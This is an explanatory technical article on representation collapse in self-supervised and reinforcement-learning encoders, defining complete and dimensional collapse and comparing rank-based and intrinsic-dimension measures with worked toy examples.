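# Representation collapse in self-supervised and reinforcement learning: complete collapse, dimensional collapse and how to detect them

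## What does it mean for a learned encoder to collapse?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or the view from a robot's camera, into a list of d numbers called a representation, where d is typically a few hundred or a few thousand. Other software then uses the representation instead of the raw input. For example, a classifier uses it to sort photographs, and a planner uses it to compare the robot's current situation with the desired one. Representation collapse is a failure of training in which the representations lose some or all of the differences between inputs. In complete collapse, the encoder gives every input the same d numbers. In dimensional collapse, the numbers still differ between inputs but vary along fewer than d directions, so part of the space the encoder could use stays empty.

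Both failures occur mostly in self-supervised learning, which trains encoders without human labels, and in reinforcement learning, which trains agents to act. A collapsed encoder can perfectly satisfy some of the usual training signals in these fields.

### Two views of one picture

Self-supervised learning trains a model on a task made from unlabelled data. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes many such tasks for images, one of which appears in most work on collapse. A program makes two altered copies of a picture, called "views", by cropping it or shifting its colours, and trains the encoder to give both views similar representations. The hope is that an encoder that ignores these changes will have to respond to what the picture shows.

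Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, the paper that gave dimensional collapse its name, studied a bare version of this training. The loss is the squared distance between the two outputs:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(T_1(x))-f(T_2(x))\rVert^2$$

Here x is a picture, T₁ and T₂ are two random alterations, f is the network, and the expectation averages over pictures and alterations. If f returns the same vector c for every input, both outputs equal c and the loss is zero, the lowest value a squared distance can take. The formula penalises differences between the outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, but it has no term that compares different pictures.

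Training does reach this solution. Hua and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 128 output numbers per picture. By the end, the outputs had a standard deviation of 0.00 across pictures, and the loss was 0.00. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen network, classified 35% of pictures correctly. A variant that forced the outputs to vary, and to vary independently of one another, reached 84%. Its final loss was 39.04, so choosing the network with the lowest loss would have selected the less accurate one.

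The 35% is well above the 10% that a classifier would get by guessing among ten classes, which is all it could do if it read a constant. During training, a small extra network called the projector sits on top of the encoder, and the loss acts on the projector's output, the embedding. After training, practitioners discard the projector and keep the layer before it, the representation, which Balestriero and colleagues note works better for later tasks. In the Hua experiment, the embedding had collapsed completely, but the representation still held a little information, which is why the classifier did better than guessing. Papers use these terms differently (Hua and colleagues count the projector as part of the encoder), so a claim that "the representation collapsed" may refer to either layer.

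### Agents, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. The state fully describes the situation, and the observation is the part or picture of it that the agent receives. In one toy world from *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026), the state is the position (x, y) of a coloured dot, the observation is a 64-by-64-pixel image of the dot on a white canvas, and an action moves the dot by a chosen amount. In a full reinforcement-learning problem, the environment also returns a reward after each action, a number that measures how well things went. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

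To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of how much discounted reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. This estimate is the value function, q. No one can hand the agent the right answer to train on, because the future has not happened yet. The standard way out is to build a target from the reward just received plus the agent's own estimate one step later:

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\,q(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

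Here r is the reward, a the action, and z the representation that the encoder computes from the observation. Training moves q(z_t, a_t) towards y_t. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent receives a reward of 1, and it estimates the value of the next situation as 10. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the present estimate is 8, training pushes it up towards 10, whether or not the later estimate of 10 is accurate. The target also shifts whenever the network changes. In *iQRL*, Scannell, Kujanpää and colleagues (2024) train their agent's values this way, summing rewards over several steps and using slowly updated copies of the value networks for the later estimate.

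The encoder of such an agent can learn from the value errors themselves. It can also learn from a self-supervised task that resembles the two-view loss, where a second network g predicts the next representation from the current one and the action:

$$L(e,g)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(e(o_t),a_t)-e(o_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

The constant solution, in which e returns c for every observation and g returns c for every input, always predicts correctly. Ivashkov and colleagues point this out for world models, networks that predict the consequences of actions, as do Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) in *LeWorldModel*. The same solution exists outside agents. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give each class label its own learned vector and train each picture's representation to match its label's vector. If all pictures and labels share one vector, the squared error is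 zero but classification accuracy is at chance.

Many methods keep the loss formula and change the update, for example with a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two sides as fixed while the other adapts. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, observe that the prediction loss still does not explicitly require the representation to stay informative or high in rank. Whether training actually collapses to a constant output depends on the method, the data and the size of the network.

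### The two definitions

Scannell and colleagues state both definitions for an agent's encoder. The representation has collapsed completely when e(o) = c for all observations o. It has collapsed dimensionally when the vectors in a d-dimensional space span only a lower-dimensional one. To check either definition on data, one takes N inputs, computes their vectors z₁ to z_N with mean z̄, and forms the covariance matrix, as Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, do for embeddings:

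$$C_{jk}=\frac1N\sum_{i}(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)(z_{ik}-\bar z_k)$$

Here z_ij is coordinate j of the vector z_i, and z̄_j is the average of that coordinate over all N inputs. The covariance matrix C is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how strongly two coordinates vary together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along perpendicular axes on which the data are uncorrelated. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues form the spectrum. Their sum is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

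Complete collapse means C = 0. The average squared distance from the mean is then zero, so every vector equals the mean and the encoder is constant on the data. Dimensional collapse means that the rank of C, the number of its non-zero eigenvalues, is below d. The variance is then zero along some direction u, so u·z is the same for every input. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (2022) treats complete collapse as the extreme case of dimensional collapse, where the rank is zero.

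Subtracting the mean is easy to forget, but it can change the rank. An encoder that returns (3, 4) for every input has a covariance of rank zero. Without the subtraction, the same computation gives rank one, because a single non-zero vector spans a line, and a completely collapsed encoder would seem to have one working dimension.

The word "collapse" also names four other phenomena. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in a generative model, such as an image generator that keeps producing nearly the same picture. Model collapse, as described in Xie and Hu's *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), is the decline of generative models over successive generations trained on AI-generated data. Neural collapse occurs late in classifier training, when the features of each class shrink to their mean and the class means move as far apart as they can. Xie and Hu describe it as often beneficial.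 The class means span one dimension fewer than there are classes, so a ten-class network tends towards rank nine, however wide it is. Posterior collapse occurs in variational autoencoders, which infer a probability distribution over hidden variables for each input. According to *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026), it means that the inferred distribution equals the one assumed beforehand, so it carries no information about the input. These terms are used loosely, and Yao and colleagues call representation collapse both "mode collapse" and "model collapse".

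### Why collapse comes in degrees

Because the definition by rank is exact, it is nearly useless on a real network. Computers commonly store these numbers to about seven significant digits, so a coordinate that should be constant will vary in its last digits. Its variance will be something like 10⁻¹² instead of zero, and the covariance will have full rank. Exact rank can also make a healthy encoder look collapsed. The covariance of an encoder's outputs on 1,000 inputs has rank at most 999, so a healthy encoder with 2,048 outputs would fail the test on a sample of that size.

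Researchers therefore look at the whole spectrum. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a method that pulls two views of a picture together and pushes different pictures apart. They plotted the singular values of the covariance matrix of its 128-number embeddings on a logarithmic scale. (For a covariance matrix, these are the same as the eigenvalues.) A group of values at the right-hand end dropped sharply. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) trained a small network with 512-number representations using SimSiam, which pulls views together but relies on a stop-gradient instead of pushing different pictures apart. When the training set held 5% or more of ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, roughly the last 80 singular values went to zero. The last 300 also decayed noticeably, and more so the more data the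 network saw. Whether 80 or 300 dimensions count as collapsed depends on the threshold, and Li and colleagues conclude that collapse "exists on a spectrum". Earlier work on SimSiam had treated it as all or nothing.

The degree of collapse also depends on the overall scale of the representation. If both covariance eigenvalues of a two-dimensional representation are 10⁻¹², its variance is spread evenly over two directions, so any measure that looks only at proportions gives two dimensions, even though all the vectors are nearly identical. *SJEPA* (2026), a study of world models, reports a similar case. Without the term that controls the representation, training made successive embeddings almost constant, and the prediction error was lower than that of every model that had not collapsed. The study reports absolute amounts of variation alongside effective rank (roughly, a count of directions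 weighted by how evenly the variance spreads over them) because effective rank does not respond to scale.

An encoder's outputs can have small variance without losing information. Multiplying every output of a good encoder by one millionth loses nothing in exact arithmetic, because a later network could undo the scaling. The encoder starts to lose information when the remaining variation shrinks to the level of rounding error or other noise. In practice, problems may start earlier, because a network that reads the representation has to learn very large weights to use it. A small eigenvalue is therefore evidence of a lost direction only relative to some noise level, and no single cutoff suits all networks.

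### Constant coordinates and coordinates that move together

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways to lose a dimension. A coordinate may stop varying, or it may keep varying but be determined by the other coordinates. To illustrate the difference, suppose four encoders each map the same four inputs to three outputs. In every encoder, the first two outputs for these inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The encoders differ only in the third output.

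| Encoder | Third output for the four inputs | Standard deviation of each output | Largest correlation between two outputs | Eigenvalues of the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: third output constant | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| B: third output copies the first | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 2, 1, 0 |
| C: third output is the sum of the first two, divided by √2 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.71 | 2, 1, 0 |
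| D: third output is the product of the first two | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Encoder A's collapse is easy to see from the standard deviations. Encoder B passes that check because its outputs all vary equally, but its third output duplicates the first and so adds no information. Encoder C's collapse is harder to detect. No output duplicates another and the largest correlation is a moderate 0.71, yet the third output can be computed from the first two. Only the eigenvalues reveal the collapse in both B and C, because the last eigenvalue of each is zero.

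Hua and colleagues saw the pattern of encoder B in a trained network. They added batch normalisation without its usual adjustable scale, a layer that brings every coordinate to unit variance within each batch of pictures. This rules out constant coordinates, and the standard deviation was 1.00. But the average strength of correlation between coordinates was 0.99, so the 128 outputs were nearly 128 copies of one number, up to sign. Adding the layer still raised linear-probe accuracy from 35% to 71%, and a further layer that also removed the correlations raised it to 84%.

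Whether a coordinate is constant or duplicates another matters more for detecting collapse than for what the encoder can do. Rotating the axes of encoder B by 45 degrees in the plane of its first and third outputs makes one of the new coordinates zero for all four inputs, as in case A. A linear classifier can absorb such a rotation into its weights. Constant and duplicated coordinates are the same loss of dimension along different axes, so checking each coordinate separately can miss a collapse that shows up in the spectrum.

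### Linear rank and intrinsic dimension

Encoder D passes every test in the table. Its outputs all vary, no two are correlated, and their covariance matrix has full rank. But the third output is the product of the first two, so it adds no information. Covariance doesn't detect this dependence because it measures only linear relationships.

The same gap appears with smooth data. Let each input be an angle t, such as the direction in which a wheel points, and let the encoder compute

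$$e(t)=(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos 2t,\ \sin 2t)$$

An encoder could map an angle t to the four outputs cos t, sin t, cos 2t and sin 2t. If all angles are equally likely, each output has mean zero and variance ½, and the product of any two different outputs averages zero. The covariance matrix is therefore ½ times the identity. Its four eigenvalues are equal and the linear rank is four, so the spectrum shows no sign of collapse. But all four outputs depend only on t, so the points lie on a closed curve in four-dimensional space. Adding cos 3t and sin 3t as outputs raises the rank to six, although the input is still a single angle.

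The intrinsic dimension of such a curve or surface is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, here one. In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a study of brain recordings, Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) explain that methods built on the covariance spectrum generally find the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. On curved data this can be far above the intrinsic dimension. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* adds that many brain regions should appear high-dimensional under linear methods even when they encode few variables.

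A smooth, deterministic encoder cannot raise the intrinsic dimension above that of its data, but it can raise the linear rank by bending the data. A high rank therefore doesn't guarantee that the encoder has kept all the information in its input. Suppose the world contains two wheels with angles s and t, and the encoder outputs the same four functions of t as before. The rank is four out of four, but the output contains no information about s.

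### Low rank in a simple world

An encoder with a low rank may be working well if the data contain only a few independent quantities. The clearest example is the dot world, where the state is two numbers. Ivashkov and colleagues trained an encoder with 64 outputs on it, and two directions ended up carrying essentially all the variance. They call the other 62 "effectively collapsed". By the definition, this is extreme dimensional collapse. Yet the encoder mapped a regular grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid in the plane of the two main directions, with some distortion near the edges, so it preserved the full state in a convenient form.

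LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues), by contrast, has a training term that pushes its 192 outputs towards a Gaussian distribution of equal width in every direction. In Two-Room, one of its test environments, a point moves between two rooms, so two numbers again describe everything in the picture. A two-dimensional sheet cannot fill 192 dimensions and can only bend through them. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained encoder. Methods that follow each point's nearest neighbours could unfold its outputs into a recognisable map of the rooms, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.92 between distances on the map and distances in the rooms. Projecting the outputs onto the two directions of largest variance folded the rooms over themselves and lowered the correlation to 0.52, because the encoder had kept the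 point's position on a curved sheet.

The bending made planning less reliable over long distances. LeWorldModel's planner picks actions by the straight-line distance between the predicted and the desired representation, and on a folded sheet two distant places can lie close together. In experiments by You and colleagues, the planner succeeded 91% of the time when the goal lay 25 steps away and 27% of the time when it lay 75 steps away. When they measured distance along the sheet instead, without retraining the encoder, success at 75 steps rose to about 95%, which shows that the encoder had kept the information the planner needed. Maes and colleagues had already noticed that their system did worst, relative to its rivals, in this environment, the simplest one. They suggested that the mismatch between a world of few dimensions and a wide Gaussian target might be the reason, but that remains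 a conjecture. The planner's failures at long range do count against treating a wide spread of representations as good in itself.

How many dimensions are enough depends on the task as well as the data. Ivashkov and colleagues also trained an encoder on a world with a second dot, which drifted at random and which no action could move. Describing that world takes four numbers, but the encoder's spectrum showed only two significant directions, those of the dot that the actions controlled. These are enough for steering the first dot, but a task such as avoiding the second dot would also need its position, which the encoder had discarded. Scannell and colleagues describe a general tension for agents, whose representation should be smaller than the observation but still hold all the information needed to predict future states and their values. They regard complete collapse as a clear problem,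 but think it less obvious that dimensional collapse is one.

In the dot world, we know in advance how many directions the encoder needs, so we can tell whether two out of 64 are too few. We don't know that number for natural photographs. If the spectrum falls off after 200 directions, the encoder may have lost information, or the photographs may not have contained any more. The spectrum alone cannot distinguish between these two cases.

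## How is collapse measured?

Most rank measurements start by passing N inputs through the encoder, stacking the outputs as the rows of an N-by-d matrix, subtracting the mean output from every row, and computing the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d of the result. Each covariance eigenvalue is λᵢ = σᵢ²/N, so eigenvalues behave like variances and singular values like standard deviations. The measurements differ in how they reduce the singular values to one number, and the same encoder can have rank 1 by one formula and rank 4 by another.

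Four encoders with d = 4 make the differences easy to see. (They are unrelated to the three-output encoders A to D considered earlier.)

- Encoder A has four uncorrelated outputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 1).
- Encoder B returns (x₁, x₂, x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Its eigenvalues are (2, 2, 0, 0).
- Encoder C returns (1, 1, 1, 1) for every input, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 in each output. Its four eigenvalues are all 10⁻¹², and for practical purposes it has collapsed completely.
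- Encoder D has four uncorrelated outputs with mean 0 and variances 100, 1, 1 and 1.

### Standard deviation per output

The cheapest check is the standard deviation of each output j, which is the square root of a diagonal entry of the covariance matrix:

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_{ij}-\bar z_j)^2}=\sqrt{C_{jj}}$$

Under complete collapse, every s_j is zero. Chen and He, who introduced SimSiam, first divide each output vector by its length. If the resulting vectors spread evenly over all directions, each s_j equals 1/√d, or 0.5 when d = 4, which gives the test a reference value. Encoder C scores less than a millionth, so the test clearly detects its collapse. Encoder B scores exactly 0.5, even though its outputs span only half of the dimensions. Li and colleagues criticise the test for this reason.

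The standard deviations also depend on the choice of axes. Encoder D has standard deviations of 10, 1, 1 and 1. Rotating its outputs so that the strong direction contributes equally to all four coordinates makes every standard deviation 5.07. The standard deviations then no longer show the imbalance, even though the distances between outputs have not changed.

The eigenvalues do not change under rotation, so the full spectrum avoids this problem, but it doesn't show what the directions represent. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, point out that an encoder for a maze could keep just the agent's two position coordinates and reach full rank by inflating some irrelevant features. The spectrum is also hundreds of numbers long, so people comparing many training runs usually want a summary.

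### Threshold ranks

A threshold rank counts directions until some criterion is met. In reinforcement learning the best-known one is srank, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It is the smallest number of singular values whose sum reaches a share 1 − δ of the total:

$$\text{srank}_\delta=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i}\ge 1-\delta\Big\}$$

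Kumar and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and apply the formula to the last hidden layer of a value network. The network's value estimate is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs, so srank approximates how many independent components the estimate can use. srank is close to d when the network maps different states to perpendicular vectors, and small when it maps many states into a low-dimensional subspace.

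A version based on principal component analysis (PCA) has the same form but sums the squares:

$$r_{\text{PCA}}=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^2}> 1-\delta\Big\}$$

The PCA rank is the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, because squared singular values are proportional to variances. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) prefer it for that reason in *No Representation, No Trust*. Squaring shrinks the contribution of weak directions. For example, encoder D has singular values in the proportions 10, 1, 1, 1. The first three add up to 12/13 of the total, or 92%, so srank needs all four. Their squares add up to 102/103 of the total, or 99.03%, so the PCA rank is 3.

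Kumar and colleagues call srank the "effective rank", but other work uses that name for the entropy formula below. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) describes srank as the number of directions that explain a given share of the variance, but its formula sums singular values, which do not measure variance.

Both of these ranks depend only on proportions. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, use an absolute cutoff ε instead and count the singular values above it:

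$$\rho_\varepsilon=\#\Big\{i:\ \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt N}>\varepsilon\Big\}$$

Dividing by √N keeps the result from growing with the sample size. Lyle and colleagues do not divide by the largest singular value, because they want to detect agents whose features all shrink towards zero. In a simplified model of training without rewards, they prove that the features converge to zero and that this count falls to 0. In the same model, srank tends to 1 under some further conditions, because the last direction to fade makes up nearly all of the sum of the singular values.

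### Effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank

Other measures avoid a cutoff. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values:

$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_k\sigma_k}$$

If k singular values are equal and the others are zero, each non-zero share is 1/k, the entropy is ln k and the effective rank is k. If the non-zero values are unequal, the effective rank is usually not a whole number. Encoder D has shares of 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, which give an entropy of 0.794 and an effective rank of 2.21.

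Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) introduced this quantity in *RankMe* as a label-free score for self-supervised models. Their version adds a tiny constant to each share to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. They preferred the entropy to a count of non-zero singular values partly because it also reflects how evenly the directions are used. They advise against using the score to compare different training methods, since performance depends on more than rank.

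Two related measures work with variances. The participation ratio, common in physics and neuroscience, and the stable rank are

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}$$

The participation ratio and the stable rank both equal k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. They weight weak directions much less than the effective rank does. For encoder D, the participation ratio is 103²/10,003 = 1.06 and the stable rank is 103/100 = 1.03, while the effective rank is 2.21. Part of the gap arises because the first two use variances and the effective rank uses standard deviations. Computing the effective rank's entropy formula from the eigenvalue shares instead lowers encoder D's score to 1.18.

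The measures differ more as the encoder gets wider. Suppose an encoder has 512 outputs and its i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i². At a 1% tolerance, its srank is 479 and its PCA rank is 54. Its effective rank is 117, its participation ratio is 2.5 and its stable rank is 1.6. A statement such as "the rank fell to 100" is therefore hard to interpret unless the formula is given.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compares the measures more systematically, using artificial spectra with 100 to 5,000 dimensions that range from perfectly flat to steeply falling. When the spectrum was nearly flat, changes in its shape altered the stable rank sharply but the effective rank only a little. Both measures grow with the number of dimensions, d, so the study divided them by d. Even then, for spectra that decay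 as a power of the index i, the scores fell as d grew, which makes encoders of different widths hard to compare.

The study also covers the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It was most sensitive for very steep spectra and nearly uninformative for nearly flat ones. By convention, the calculation leaves out singular values of exactly zero, so encoder B gets a perfect score of 1, the same as encoder A. If rounding errors turn B's two zeros into tiny positive numbers, the score can jump into the millions.

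### Area under the curve and power-law exponent

Li and colleagues summarise the spectrum by how quickly its running total rises. They add up the singular values from the largest down, divide each partial sum by the total, and average the results:

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i}\sigma_j}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k}$$

This measure is the area under the explained-variance curve, though the formula again sums singular values instead of variances. Unlike with rank, a higher value means more collapse. Li and colleagues give the range as 0.5 to 1, but the exact minimum is (d + 1)/(2d), which is 0.501 for their 512-output networks and 0.625 for d = 4. An area near the minimum means the spectrum is even, and an area of 1 means all the variance lies in a single direction. Intermediate values are ambiguous. For example, encoder D, which has lost no dimensions, scores 0.885,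 slightly higher than the 0.875 of encoder B, which has lost two outright.

The power-law exponent of α-ReQ, a metric that Agrawal and colleagues proposed in 2022, describes the steepness of the decline. It assumes that the eigenvalues follow

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$$

so that a plot of ln λᵢ against ln i is a straight line with slope −α. A flat spectrum has α = 0, and a large α means that a few directions hold most of the variance. Agrawal and colleagues argue that good representations have an α near 1, so here neither a higher nor a lower score is better in general.

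The fit depends heavily on which eigenvalues it includes. A least-squares line through all four eigenvalues of encoder D gives α = 3.37, but leaving out the first gives α = 0. The fit fails for encoder B because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Arputharaj and colleagues fit every model from the tenth eigenvalue to the one at 90% of d, so that their results are at least consistent. They also found that real image encoders with about 1,000 outputs often have a spectrum that is nearly flat over most of its length and then drops sharply, which a straight line describes badly whatever the range.

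### LiDAR

All the measures so far treat variance as useful, but an encoder can also fill its output space with noise. LiDAR (linear discriminant analysis rank), from Thilak and colleagues, tries to discount it. The user builds groups of inputs that should mean the same thing, typically several altered views of one picture. Let Σ_b be the covariance of the group means, and Σ_w the average covariance inside the groups, with a small constant added to its diagonal so that it has an inverse. LiDAR divides one by the other and takes the entropy-based rank of the eigenvalues μᵢ of the result:

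$$M=\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},\qquad \text{LiDAR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big),\quad q_i=\frac{\mu_i}{\sum_k\mu_k}$$

Consider an encoder with four uncorrelated outputs. The first two depend on the picture, with a variance of 1 between pictures and 0.01 between views of the same picture. The other two respond only to the random cropping, with a variance of 1 between views and none between pictures. The total variances are 1.01, 1.01, 1 and 1, so the effective rank is 4. The ratios of variance between groups to variance within them are 100, 100, 0 and 0, so LiDAR is 2. (With only a few views per picture, some of the cropping noise leaks into the group means and raises the score.)

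The LiDAR score depends on how the user defines the groups. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) trained small encoders on synthetic images generated from three known numbers, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy. The two training views of an image shared all three numbers. By mistake, the first evaluation used LiDAR groups whose members shared the energy but not the shape. LiDAR therefore treated differences in shape as noise, and the direction with the largest eigenvalue followed the energy. When the encoder got worse at representing energy, that eigenvalue shrank, the spectrum became more even and the LiDAR score rose, as if the encoder had improved.

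### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

Every rank in this section equals 4 for the encoder from the previous section that wraps a single angle into a closed curve. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use distances between nearby points instead. The TwoNN estimator, which Arputharaj and colleagues use, measures the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

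In a k-dimensional space, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like rᵏ, provided that the density is about constant nearby. From this it follows that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a number m with probability m⁻ᵏ. Choosing the k that makes the observed ratios most likely gives

$$\hat k=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\mu_i}$$

The median ratio is 2^(1/k), which is 2 on a curve, 1.19 in four dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. In high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away, so the estimate depends on very small differences in distance. Arputharaj and colleagues note that the estimate is moderately too low for dimensions above about 20. They average it over batches and found a typical spread of 7.6% between batches.

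The estimate would be close to 1 for the closed curve and close to 2 for encoder B with Gaussian inputs. For encoder C it would be close to 4, because the noise forms a small four-dimensional cloud and a ratio of distances does not change when the whole cloud shrinks. Even in an otherwise good encoder, noise larger than the typical distance between neighbours makes the estimate for a thin sheet too high. If two inputs produce identical outputs, r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined.

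### The four encoders compared

The table shows the values of the spectrum-based formulas for the four encoders, assuming a very large sample. Encoder C has two columns because its values depend on whether one subtracts the mean output first. The other three have a mean output of zero, so subtracting it changes nothing.

| Measurement | A | B | C, mean subtracted | C, mean kept | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
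| Total variance (with the mean kept: mean squared length) | 4 | 4 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 4 | 103 |
| srank, 1% tolerance | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| PCA threshold rank, 1% tolerance | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Number of σᵢ/√N above 0.01 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 2.21 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Area under the curve | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0.885 |
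| Power-law exponent α | 0 | undefined | 0 | 21 | 3.37 |

All the ranks are the same for encoder B, where two directions are missing and the other two are equally strong. They differ most for encoder D, which hasn't collapsed by the definition, since no eigenvalue is zero, but has 97% of its variance in one direction. If the three weak directions contain little noise, a classifier that rescales its inputs can use them easily, while a planner that compares straight-line distances will mostly respond to the strong direction.

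Encoder A uses its four dimensions perfectly and encoder C has collapsed, yet after C's mean is subtracted, they get the same score on every measure that uses only proportions. Only the total variance and the count with an absolute cutoff distinguish them. A rank should therefore be reported with an absolute measure of variance, most simply the sum of the eigenvalues.

That number also needs a reference point, and the squared length of the mean output is a useful one. For encoder C the squared length is 4, and the variance is a trillionth of that. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so C's variation of 0.000001 covers only a handful of representable values. Outputs that vary by 0.000001 around zero avoid this problem, because floating-point numbers near zero keep their full seven digits.

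### Subtracting the mean

The formulas for srank, effective rank and Lyle and colleagues' count do not subtract the mean. This can make collapse easy to see, as with encoder C, whose effective rank is about 1 when the mean is kept. But its count above the cutoff is also 1, and that count reaches 0 only if the features themselves vanish.

Keeping the mean can also make a healthy encoder look collapsed. Many networks end in a ReLU layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their outputs have positive means. For example, 512 independent outputs, each the ReLU of a standard Gaussian variable, have an effective rank and a stable rank of 512 when the mean is subtracted. With the mean kept, the effective rank falls only to 486, but the stable rank falls to 3.1, because the mean vector is much longer than the standard deviation in any direction.

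Subtracting the mean can also change the trend in effective rank. In Kakati's 96-output encoders, the mean was the largest direction in the spectrum, which partly explains why the effective rank stayed far below 96. As the mean's share fell during training, the effective rank rose. Between two chosen checkpoints, the effective rank rose in all 13 runs Kakati examined with the mean kept, and in 11 of the 13 with the mean subtracted.

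The order of operations also matters when computing the covariance. Averaging the products of the raw outputs and then subtracting the products of their means requires, for encoder C, subtracting 1 from 1.000000000001, which 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot distinguish from 1. Subtracting the mean from each vector first avoids this problem.

### Normalisation layers

Some layers fix the statistic that a test measures. Batch normalisation, used in Hua and colleagues' network, rescales each output to a standard deviation close to 1, even when the encoder's outputs barely vary. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, adds 0.00001 to the variance and divides each output by the square root of the result. If a nearly collapsed encoder's outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01, they leave this layer with a standard deviation of 0.95. Measuring before the layer avoids this problem.

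Layer normalisation subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates and rescales the result, so the coordinates add up to zero. A 512-output encoder that ends in such a layer therefore has a rank of at most 511. The layer usually also applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate, but these don't restore the missing direction. Dividing each vector by its length removes information about scale. If an encoder returns only tiny noise around zero, the division produces vectors of length 1 pointing in all directions, which look like the output of a healthy encoder.

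Effective rank also depends on the layer where it is measured. Garrido and colleagues compute it on the embeddings, the projector's output, while Arputharaj and colleagues use the representation, because published models usually come without their projectors. Kakati's training method pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution, so their effective rank stayed near its maximum at both checkpoints and did not reflect the changes in the layer below.

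### Sample size

Besides capping the rank, a limited sample makes the spectrum look less uniform than it is, even when the sample size N is larger than d. For an encoder with d uncorrelated outputs of equal variance, random matrix theory predicts a measured participation ratio of about d/(1 + d/N) instead of the true value, d. With 2,048 outputs, the measured ratio is about 1,024 for 2,048 samples and about 1,900 for 25,600 samples.

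Garrido and colleagues found that 25,600 samples were enough to estimate effective rank accurately in their image models. Lyle and colleagues used 5,000 states for their agents, and Touati and colleagues used 100,000. An agent's sample can be less varied than its size suggests, because consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical. If 5,000 consecutive frames show only a few distinct situations, the rank will reflect the sample rather than the encoder. It is safest to compare checkpoints on one fixed set of inputs.

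### Choice of cutoff

Threshold ranks can change abruptly with the tolerance. Encoder D has a PCA rank of 3 at a tolerance of 1%, 2 at 2% and 1 at 3%. Its srank is 4 at all three tolerances and drops to 3 only when the tolerance reaches 7.7%.

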